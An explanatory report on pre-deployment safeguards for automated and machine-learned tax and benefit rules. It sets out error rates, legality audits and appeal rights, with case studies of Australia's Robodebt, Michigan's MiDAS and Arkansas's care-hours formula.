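# Pre-deployment safeguards for machine-learned tax and benefit rules

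## What machine-learned tax and benefit rules are

Tax authorities and benefit agencies repeatedly decide how much a person owes, whether a person qualifies for help and for how much, and whose return or claim to check. Computers have done much of this work for decades, and more recently they have begun to supply part of the rules as well. In a machine-learned rule, or learned rule, a program sets the content, such as a score, a cut-off or a rate, by fitting it to past records or by training in a simulation. Officials still choose what the program should aim at and which records it may use, but nobody writes out the conditions one by one.

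The word "automated" does not show this difference. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian agencies, quoted in Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, uses one term for both systems that calculate a payment from a formula in legislation and systems that predict by machine learning. Sorting systems by how much of the rule is learned is more useful.

### Four kinds of system

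Hand-written rules are at one end of the range. People write them, a computer applies them, and no part of them comes from data. For example, a program might pay a fixed allowance per child and withdraw it above a certain income. Such a rule treats like cases alike, but it can still go wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, describes how programmers mistranslate a policy into code or decide for themselves a question that the policy makers left vague. The software may also have no field for a fact that would change the answer.

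A risk score is a number predicting how likely a claim or tax return is to be wrong, and an agency uses it to choose whom to check. Not every score is learned. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes questionnaires, used to rank people for scarce help, that add one point if the applicant answers yes to any of the first four questions. In a learned score, a program works out from past cases how many points each answer should carry. The score affects who is investigated but doesn't change the law on who qualifies. How much an investigation harms a person depends on whether payments continue in the meantime.

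A learned eligibility test uses a model's prediction to determine who gets the money. Governments use these tests where they lack good income records, as Togo did when it used mobile-phone data to select recipients of cash transfers. A person wrongly predicted to be ineligible receives nothing, even if no investigator acts on the prediction.

The last kind is a learned schedule. A tax schedule is the set of marginal rates and income brackets that turns income into tax owed, and a program can search for the schedule that does best on a stated objective, such as a balance of total income and equality. Researchers have done this in simulated economies, most famously with the AI Economist. The resulting schedule is a candidate for the law itself and would apply to everyone. Its output can't be checked against case files, so reviewers can only ask whether the objective is right and whether the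 simulated people behave enough like real ones.

Several of the failures that people cite as warnings about AI belong to the first kind. The usual example is Australia's Robodebt, which sent welfare recipients demands for debts they often did not owe. Anton van den Hengel, who directs a research centre on machine reasoning in Adelaide, said that it involved no AI, only human decisions applied at scale (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). British courts also convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud on the evidence of faulty software that had not learned from data. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats that case as one of many harms that people commonly blame on machine learning but that ordinary software can cause without it.

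So the lessons of these cases do not automatically apply to learned rules, and extending them requires an argument. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight of benefit systems, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue for treating learned rules together with software that applies fixed eligibility rules. In both, they argue, bad input data that a caseworker might have spotted goes unnoticed, and nobody is left to apply judgement to unusual cases. When either fails, the harm spreads further than it would from one official's mistake, its cause is harder to find, and the people affected have more trouble contesting it. They acknowledge that others prefer a narrower definition of AI, arguing that fixed-rule software raises concerns of its own.

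Their argument holds for what happens after a decision (notice, reasons, correction and repayment) but is weaker for what happens before launch. A lawyer can check a hand-written rule by comparing it with the statute. The same comparison may reveal very little about a learned rule, because its faults can originate in the past cases it was learned from. A learned rule therefore needs additional checks as well as those that would catch a bad hand-written rule.

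### Training data, labels and proxies

Engineers build a learned rule from training data, which are past cases with recorded circumstances and outcomes. The recorded outcome that the model has to predict is called the label. For a risk score, the label might be "investigation found an error". The program finds the combination of circumstances that best predicts the label in the past cases, and the agency applies it to new ones. The result is usually a number, and officials choose the cut-off above which they act.

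Most of the problems start with the label, which an official once recorded. If investigators were harsher with some claimants than with others, the model will reproduce that harshness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* observes that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective outcome really imitate past human judgement. Claims that nobody investigated have no label, so the training data describe the people officials already suspected. The remedy is a random check sample, in which the agency picks cases by lot and investigates them fully. This gives true error rates because officials don't choose the cases. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* adds the subtler problem that the officials who made the old decisions often knew more than they recorded. For example, a caseworker may have seen the condition of a flat but recorded only the rent.

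A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. Some proxies are inputs, such as language skill standing in for ethnicity in a model that has no field for ethnicity. Others are labels. The textbook chapter describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need but had the model predict health costs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they sought and received less care, so the algorithm underestimated how much the programme would help them, even though it predicted costs well. The chapter also raises the possibility that the health system wanted to save money all along, in which case the label matched the goal and the goal was at fault. The same doubt can arise about a benefit agency that trains a model to find overpayments.

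One advantage of a learned rule is that its makers must state a target, which makers of hand-written rules can often avoid doing. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang examined how American housing authorities rank applicants for help with rent. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although the scheme's purpose seems to be to relieve those burdens, and they rarely explained why. A model trained to predict rent burden would have made that choice explicit. It would also have made it harder to consider anything else, such as what applicants deserve or other kinds of need.

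### The errors, and why most flags can be wrong

A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a correct claim or return that the system marks as suspect. An exclusion error is an eligible person whom the programme refuses or misses, and an inclusion error is an ineligible person whom it pays. The first term is used mainly for risk scores and the other two for tests of eligibility, but a wrongful flag becomes an exclusion error if the agency stops the payment because of it or the claimant gives up on the paperwork that follows.

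Exclusion errors also happen without machine learning, so older systems are not an error-free standard for judging new ones. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that American states deny one in three applicants for food assistance because they do not get through the process, without finding them ineligible. Some of those applicants would presumably have been found ineligible anyway, so the figure is an upper limit on this kind of exclusion error.

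Wrongful flags are more common than most people expect because correct claims usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong, and its model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. The model then flags 1,600 wrong claims and 4,900 correct ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are wrongful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
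|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are right and 4,900 are not. About three flags in four fall on people whose claims were correct. The model is no worse than it looked; correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is bigger than a large share of a small one. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong claims that the model flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

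*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 10% and the same model, 64% of the flags would be right. With *p* at 2%, the agency would have to lower *f* to about 1.6% for half of them to be right.

A vendor could advertise that the model in the same table classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would score 98%. The model is still useful. If investigators picked 6,500 claims at random, they would expect to find 130 wrong ones, and with the model they find 1,600, about twelve times as many. Whether that gain justifies mistakenly flagging 4,900 claims depends on what happens after a flag. If a caseworker rereads the file, 4,900 unnecessary readings may be acceptable. If a flag stops a payment or opens a fraud case, it harms 4,900 households whose claims were correct.

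Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower cut-off, for example, catches some of the 400 wrong claims that were missed but also flags more correct claims. Neither the data nor the program can settle where the cut-off should be, because that depends on how one weighs an overpayment against the trouble caused to an innocent person.

### Four safeguards

An audit here means a test of a rule, its data and its legal basis by people who did not build the rule. A tax audit, by contrast, checks one taxpayer's return. The Law Council of Australia asked the Australian Senate inquiry for more continuous checks, in which people would audit automated decisions at random and pay particular attention to groups that cannot easily get legal help.

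A staged rollout applies a rule to a growing share of people, with measurements and a decision to continue or stop at each stage. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Amanda Renteria, chief executive of the non-profit Code for America, similarly advises trying a system in small counties first and watching for a sharp drop in the number of people found eligible.

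An appeal right lets a person learn the reasons for a decision and contest it before someone with the power to change it. The Australian Council of Social Service told Australia's Parliament that the reasons should include an understandable and technically accurate account of how the agency used AI.

A distributional check calculates who gains, who loses and who bears the errors, by income and by group. The 5% rate of wrongful flags in the example above is an average. The rate could be 13% among 20,000 correct claims from one minority and just under 3% among the other 78,000, and nobody would know without calculating the rate for each group.

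### How widely American states use such systems in 2026

The spread of AI in benefit programmes is easy to track in the United States, where states run large programmes under federal rules and the health policy organisation KFF surveys them every year. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by KFF and Georgetown University of officials who run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. As of January 2026, 22 states used AI in Medicaid, including 15 that used it in eligibility and enrolment. (The survey counts the District of Columbia as a state, and Florida did not answer.) An earlier KFF survey, summarised in Becker's Payer Issues' *How Medicaid redeterminations reshaped states’ policies*, found only five states using AI for eligibility and enrolment.

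Few of these uses are learned rules in the sense set out above. Seven states use AI to help staff look up policy, five to pull details such as income from uploaded documents, and one to improve data matching. Thirteen have chatbots on their websites. A program that misreads a payslip can still cause someone to lose their insurance, but it does so by putting a wrong number into a hand-written rule. More uses of AI are coming because, from January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to show that they work or are exempt, and renew every six months. Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* gives a count, also from KFF, of six states that have begun using AI to meet the new federal requirements and 21 that are still deciding.

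Risk scores are appearing in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), where states have a financial motive to reduce payment errors. The federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, most states will have to pay part of it from October 2027. Each state's share will depend on its payment error rate, which counts both underpayments and overpayments. States with rates of 6% or more will generally owe 5, 10 or 15% of the cost. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025. Maryland's rate was 13.64% in fiscal year 2024, and the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) reported that the state could owe $240 million a year.

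The software costs little compared with sums like that. Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that scores potential errors in SNAP cases by risk, so that staff can review the most likely ones first. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. Florida's legislature has set aside $4 million for machine learning, despite the doubts of seven members of Congress who called the technology "relatively unproven". Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with hand-written indicators and looks for errors before a case is approved. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that their systems assist caseworkers and that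 caseworkers still make the decisions.

States have published little about errors. Nevada has said that its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that was in order, which is the *f* in the formula above. Without it, nobody outside the department can work out how likely a flagged case is to contain an error. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked for evidence that the tool works, and whether it makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with applicants whose first language is not English. The main federal error rate will not supply the answer because, as the finance writer Michael Ryan pointed out to Blake, it leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore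 improve its score and lower its bill while an eligible family is denied benefits.

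## Australia's Robodebt: a rule that did not match the law

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government programme that tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits by comparing benefit records with tax records. It began with pilots in 2015, and ministers abandoned its central method in November 2019. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

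The hand-written rule fits in a few lines, and government lawyers found its fault before launch. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later established who had known what. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on who qualified.

### How the scheme turned a year's income into a debt

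Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. Employers tell the tax office what they paid a worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The law blog barnoldlaw (2023), in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, reproduces the inquiry's account of how Human Services used these records. For years it had compared them and picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped most of the investigation:

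1. A program compared the income that employers had reported for a person with the income that the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, the department sent a letter telling the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. This is income averaging.
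4. The program recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the average. If the person had received more than that, the difference became a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department recovered the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The person truthfully declares no earnings while on benefits, but the employer has reported the whole year as the period of work.

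| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

Averaging assigns A$13,000 of income to fortnights when the person had none. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. With averaged earnings of A$1,000, the entitlement drops to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$175. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, and the penalty brings the bill to A$6,077.50, although the person owes nothing.

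The yearly totals in the table agree, so a tester who checked only the program's arithmetic against the tax record would have found no error. Averaging is reliable if the person earned the same amount every fortnight and the employer gave the right dates, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, noted on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that the method works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

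Human Services had evidence of the problem before launch. Its analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but it was a clear reason to stop and measure them.

### The reversed burden of proof

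The department had previously treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, it treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove the debt, which shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient.

Few people could easily meet that burden. The letters asked about work up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Human Services left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Moynihan's *Robodebt* describes how people using the online system who clicked "Next" without reading to the end of a legal text conceded the overpayment. Others confirmed a correct annual total without any warning that the program would then spread it over the wrong fortnights. By 27 January 2017,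 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The program recorded a debt whenever someone failed to disprove one, so the share of letters that ended in a debt did not measure its accuracy. The department still defended its record by pointing out that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The label "debt raised" would also have been worthless for training a model later, because it mostly captured who had not replied or had lost their payslips. Recalculating a random sample of several hundred debts from pay records would have given an estimate of the true error rate.

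### What officials knew before launch

The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income. It allows averaging in defined circumstances, but a Human Services paper of June 2014 wrongly treated one of those provisions as general permission to average. Later that year, lawyers at Social Services warned that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser there strongly opposed the plan in January 2015. In February, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a paper stating that the plan would need new legislation.

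The proposal sent to the cabinet's expenditure committee in March 2015 left out averaging. Officials wrote that no legislation was needed and that the way of assessing income would not change. The committee approved the proposal. The government expected the whole package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. To make averaging lawful, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to retrospectively change people's entitlements from years earlier, and the inquiry thought they would certainly have met opposition.

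Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015, with staff doing by hand what the online system would later do. The first phase involved 1,000 people and the second 1,600. The pilot mainly measured whether people responded, and about 60% did not, far more than the budget had assumed. Because the scheme averaged the income of people who did not respond, the inquiry concluded that 60% of the planned cases would probably end in inaccurate debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but it never got past the draft stage.

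The department never properly evaluated the pilot, which would have required getting pay records for some of the people who had not replied and finding out what they actually owed. It also left itself no time to act on the results, because the full manual programme began on 1 July 2015. The online version followed in July 2016 as a limited release, without any user testing of the screens recipients would see.

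In September 2016 the department went from a release covering about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) records that the department expected to make about 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the previous yearly number of reviews. This looked like a staged rollout, but the department had set no error rate at which it would stop.

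### The warnings and the end of the scheme

By the end of 2016, newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts. On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review benefit decisions, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and its head of appeals later accepted that this amounted to admitting the tribunal was right. The department corrected the debts of people who won such cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

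The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also looked into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services withheld its 2014 legal advice, then gave the Ombudsman the advice along with a false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules matched the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, which the department paid for but never had finalised.

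Court cases ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, Human Services recalculated it in the hope of ending the case without a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion, and in September he advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. In November, five years after the first internal legal advice, the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect in a case that Deanna Amato had brought.

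The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The inquiry put the total written off at A$1.751 billion, which Carney takes to include the refunds. The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.772 billion. The inquiry estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million. The inquiry also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

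The government settled a class action in November 2020, and claimants later appealed, arguing that the compensation was too low. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of that appeal, which added A$475 million to the compensation.

The inquiry had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during the drafting of the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

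### An audit of legality

A legality audit compares what a program does, step by step, with what the statute allows. For a scheme like Robodebt, the two central questions are whether the program computes the quantity named in the statute, and who must prove the facts. The table applies both questions to Robodebt, along with two smaller points from the inquiry.

| | What the law required | What the scheme did |
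|---|---|---|
| Income | Actual income in each fortnight | Divided a longer period's income evenly |
| Proof of a debt | Evidence of an overpayment | Treated a failure to disprove the average as enough |
| 10% penalty | Evidence that the person had failed to report income | Inferred that failure from the average |
| Demand for information | A formal notice under the legislation | Sent letters telling people they "need to tell us" |

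A lawyer with the statute and a description of the program could have completed this table in 2015 without reading any code. Lawyers at Social Services had in effect already answered the first question correctly, but officials could leave their answer out of the proposal that ministers approved. An audit of legality therefore needs a rule about who must see the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice on that point attached. The proposal should also state whether the government's central legal office has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.

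The second question matters just as much for learned rules. A risk score can give an agency a good reason to review a claim, as a discrepancy did before Robodebt. But a law that requires people to repay overpayments does not require repayment just because a claim resembles earlier claims that were overpaid. The agency still needs evidence about the claim itself.

This audit cannot establish that a rule is accurate or fair. If Parliament had authorised averaging, the scheme would have passed the audit, and the person in the example above would still have received a bill for A$6,077.50.

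### When the law changes and the program does not

A program that matches the law at launch may stop matching it when the law changes. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits get demerit points for missed appointments or job applications and can eventually lose their payments. Software automates much of this process. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to require officials to consider whether to cancel a payment at all, even when the person had no reasonable excuse.

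The process did not include that step. According to Brookes's *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that the system kept cancelling payments automatically until 2024 if it held no record of a reasonable excuse. More than 1,000 people lost payments this way. External lawyers alerted the employment department in September 2023, and it had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024, but it did not pause cancellations until July. Even after that, dozens of people wrongly lost payments. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to jobseekers.

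To find this fault, an auditor would have had to ask at what point in the process a person exercised the judgement that the new law required. Checking the program's calculations would not have revealed it. The practical remedy is to list the legal provisions behind each automated step and audit the step again whenever one of them is amended. If staff cannot update the step before the amendment takes effect, they should suspend it.

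Parliament had foreseen some of the danger and required the department to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for the automated parts of the system. The department stopped work on it in 2023, saying it did not want to conflict with the government's coming reforms of automated decisions. The Ombudsman rejected that reason after a delay of more than three years. The department has since agreed to establish the framework.

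### Australia's reforms and Carney's stress test

Those coming reforms stem largely from Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider one legal framework for automated decisions in public services. The framework would give people a clear route to review, require departments to explain their systems in plain language online, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The government's response, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle. It rejected another proposal, to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Officials had concealed the use of averaging in such documents.

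Carney tested the existing reforms with a thought experiment. He imagined a future government introducing a scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, or one that used sophisticated machine learning and promised equally attractive savings. He asked whether people would discover the system and be able to have its decisions reviewed, whether a successful challenge would help others in the same position, and whether the government would then correct the fault.

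Carney finds the reforms weak on discovery. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Carney thinks this may reveal that a system exists but not how it works.

Review is now easier to obtain because a new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one and departments can no longer avoid scrutiny with the tactics they used during Robodebt. But Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts, or around 400 of the 794,000, reached external review. A fault in a mass system can therefore continue for years even if the tribunal correctly decides every case it hears.

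The new tribunal can try to close that gap by referring a recurring problem to the responsible department or to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. A department that receives a referral has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal's first referral concerned another unlawful way of assigning earnings to fortnights. The council declined to hold an inquiry, but officials had already suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably quickly. The tribunal did not detect the jobseeker cancellations, so it never referred them.

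Carney concludes that the reforms are necessary but quite insufficient against faults that affect many people at once. A thought experiment cannot show how officials will behave, and Carney, who ruled on Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, is judging a system he worked in. The number of debts that reached review is harder to dispute. Robodebt ended because it was unlawful and a court could say so. Victims of a lawful scheme that was wrong just as often would not have that remedy.

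## Notice, reasons and appeal: Michigan, Arkansas and South Africa

Robodebt recipients could ask for a review, but very few of the debts reached an outside tribunal. Governments often defend automated decisions by saying that people can appeal when the computer gets their case wrong. An appeal works only if people receive the decision, learn the reason for it and reach someone who can change it before it does serious harm. Programmes in Michigan, Arkansas and South Africa failed at different steps in this process.

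### Michigan: how a mismatch became a fraud finding

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. One of its uses was to decide whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. MiDAS was a hand-written rule built from logic trees, which are branching series of if-then questions. In one of several lawsuits about it, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software could take a case from first suspicion to collection:

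1. The program compared employers' records with the claimant's own reports and flagged a discrepancy as possible misrepresentation.
2. It generated a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave the claimant ten days to answer.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or picked certain answers, it recorded a finding of fraud.
4. It issued a notice of the finding.
5. It began collecting the money, by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

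Staff could take over any of these stages except the second.

Many of the discrepancies came from income averaging, as in Robodebt, except that the agency spread a quarter's wages over its weeks.

Such a calculation produced a debt in Australia, but in Michigan it led to an accusation of fraud, with a penalty of 400% on top of the repayment. Fraud requires intent, which a wage record cannot show, so MiDAS used the questionnaire to assess it. One question, reproduced in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. An unanswered questionnaire had the same effect as a damaging answer, according to the 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw.

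Many people did not answer the questionnaires because they never saw them. The program posted them to claimants' online accounts, and in some cases failed to send them at all. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so questionnaires went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to log in. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the system did not notify them any other way. State auditors said in April 2016 that the agency needed to do better at telling people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

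### The two error rates

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and then began reviewing about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people. The computer had decided more than 20,000 of these cases alone, with an error rate of 93%, as reported by the Associated Press (2017). It had flagged the other 28,000 or so, but staff had played some part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of this second group and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

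Writers often apply the higher figure to everyone the agency accused. The law professor Gilman (2026), for example, writes in *Code and Consequences* that MiDAS accused over 40,000 people without any human involvement and that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The agency's count does not support that, though its figure for the cases staff handled is still high.

The error rate was half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The agency's reasons for the reversals are more informative than this comparison.

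| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% | 4,948 |
| Claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 |
| Hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. Most of the errors that staff let through therefore came from a method that the agency had told them to use and that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Caseworkers do not catch the faults in a rule by applying it correctly. The 15% represents about 1,000 cases in which contacting the claimant was enough to overturn a finding of fraud.

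The 47.5% measures how often the agency had accused someone of fraud without adequate evidence. A reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent, because the agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

### Bauserman's appeal and the lawsuit

Grant Bauserman collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had been ineligible, had misled it and owed $19,910. As the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he protested online within the time limit. The agency passed his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency seized his tax refund. It did not read what he had submitted until 30 September, when it declared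 its findings void. It later returned the money.

Teddy Broe, another claimant, missed the first chance to protest. He told the agency in April 2015 that its earlier messages had not reached him, and by then it had assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest.

Bauserman and Broe sued on behalf of everyone in their position, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard. The state replied that they could not claim damages for a breach of the Michigan constitution. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 against the state. The majority held that people can sue Michigan for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution gives enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. It found the ordinary benefit appeal inadequate because the claimants were challenging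 the use of MiDAS to take their property, not just the result in their own cases. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to sue for damages.

The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the agency had violated the constitution. The state settled that autumn for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency had stopped making automated fraud findings seven years earlier, and Gilman reports that more than a thousand of the accused had declared bankruptcy.

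### The Mathews test applied to MiDAS

American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce it
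- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because the court thought that disability decisions rested on fairly reliable medical reports, that people who won later would get back pay, and that paying everyone until a hearing would be expensive. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

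The test favours the claimants much more strongly in Michigan. The private interests at stake were wages, tax refunds and a person's reputation for honesty. The risk of error and the value of more procedure are both unusually well documented, since the agency's reviewers overturned findings after asking claimants for information or reading what had already arrived. The burden on the state was modest. Eldridge wanted payments to continue while he waited, but Michigan was mostly using MiDAS to recover money it had paid out long before. Waiting for a caseworker to telephone the claimant would have delayed a repayment without increasing the amount at risk.

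A rough calculation makes the comparison clearer, although judges do not work this way. Let *e* be the share of findings that are wrong, *k* the share of those that an extra check would catch, *L* the loss from a wrongful finding and *C* the cost of a check. The check is worth its cost if

*e* × *k* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that a telephone call would have caught half the wrongful findings, and that each wrongful finding cost its victim $2,000. With *e* at 0.93, the agency should have been willing to spend up to $930 on every call. Even at an error rate of 5%, it should have been willing to spend up to $50.

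The Mathews test is among the precedents for *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), another MiDAS case, decided by the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals. The test is limited as a guide to design because an agency needs an estimate of *e* to apply it, and Michigan calculated its error rates only after it had accused 40,000 people. A random check sample before launch would have provided the estimate while it could still affect the decision.

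### Arkansas and Idaho: cuts that nobody could explain

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat so that they can stay at home. Until 2016 a nurse assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. In 2016 the state replaced that judgement with a formula. The nurse still went through a long questionnaire, but a program used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed allowance of hours. The state chose the allowances, but the sorting was partly learned, because researchers had derived the groups statistically from records of the care people used.

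Colin Lecher described the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Because the formula sorted people into groups, a slightly different score on one of a few questions could reduce a person's help by dozens of hours a month. The nurses, who had entered the answers and received a number from the computer, could not explain why.

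The state defended the formula as more consistent than nurses, who might give different hours to people with the same needs. That advantage depends on the program applying the formula correctly. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who later co-wrote the guide *Rethinking the Loop*, sued on behalf of people whose care the state had cut. The litigation revealed that the software vendor had installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes and had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The coding error affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. An ordinary appeal probably would not have uncovered either mistake, because a hearing officer who saw only the questionnaire and the total could not check the steps between them.

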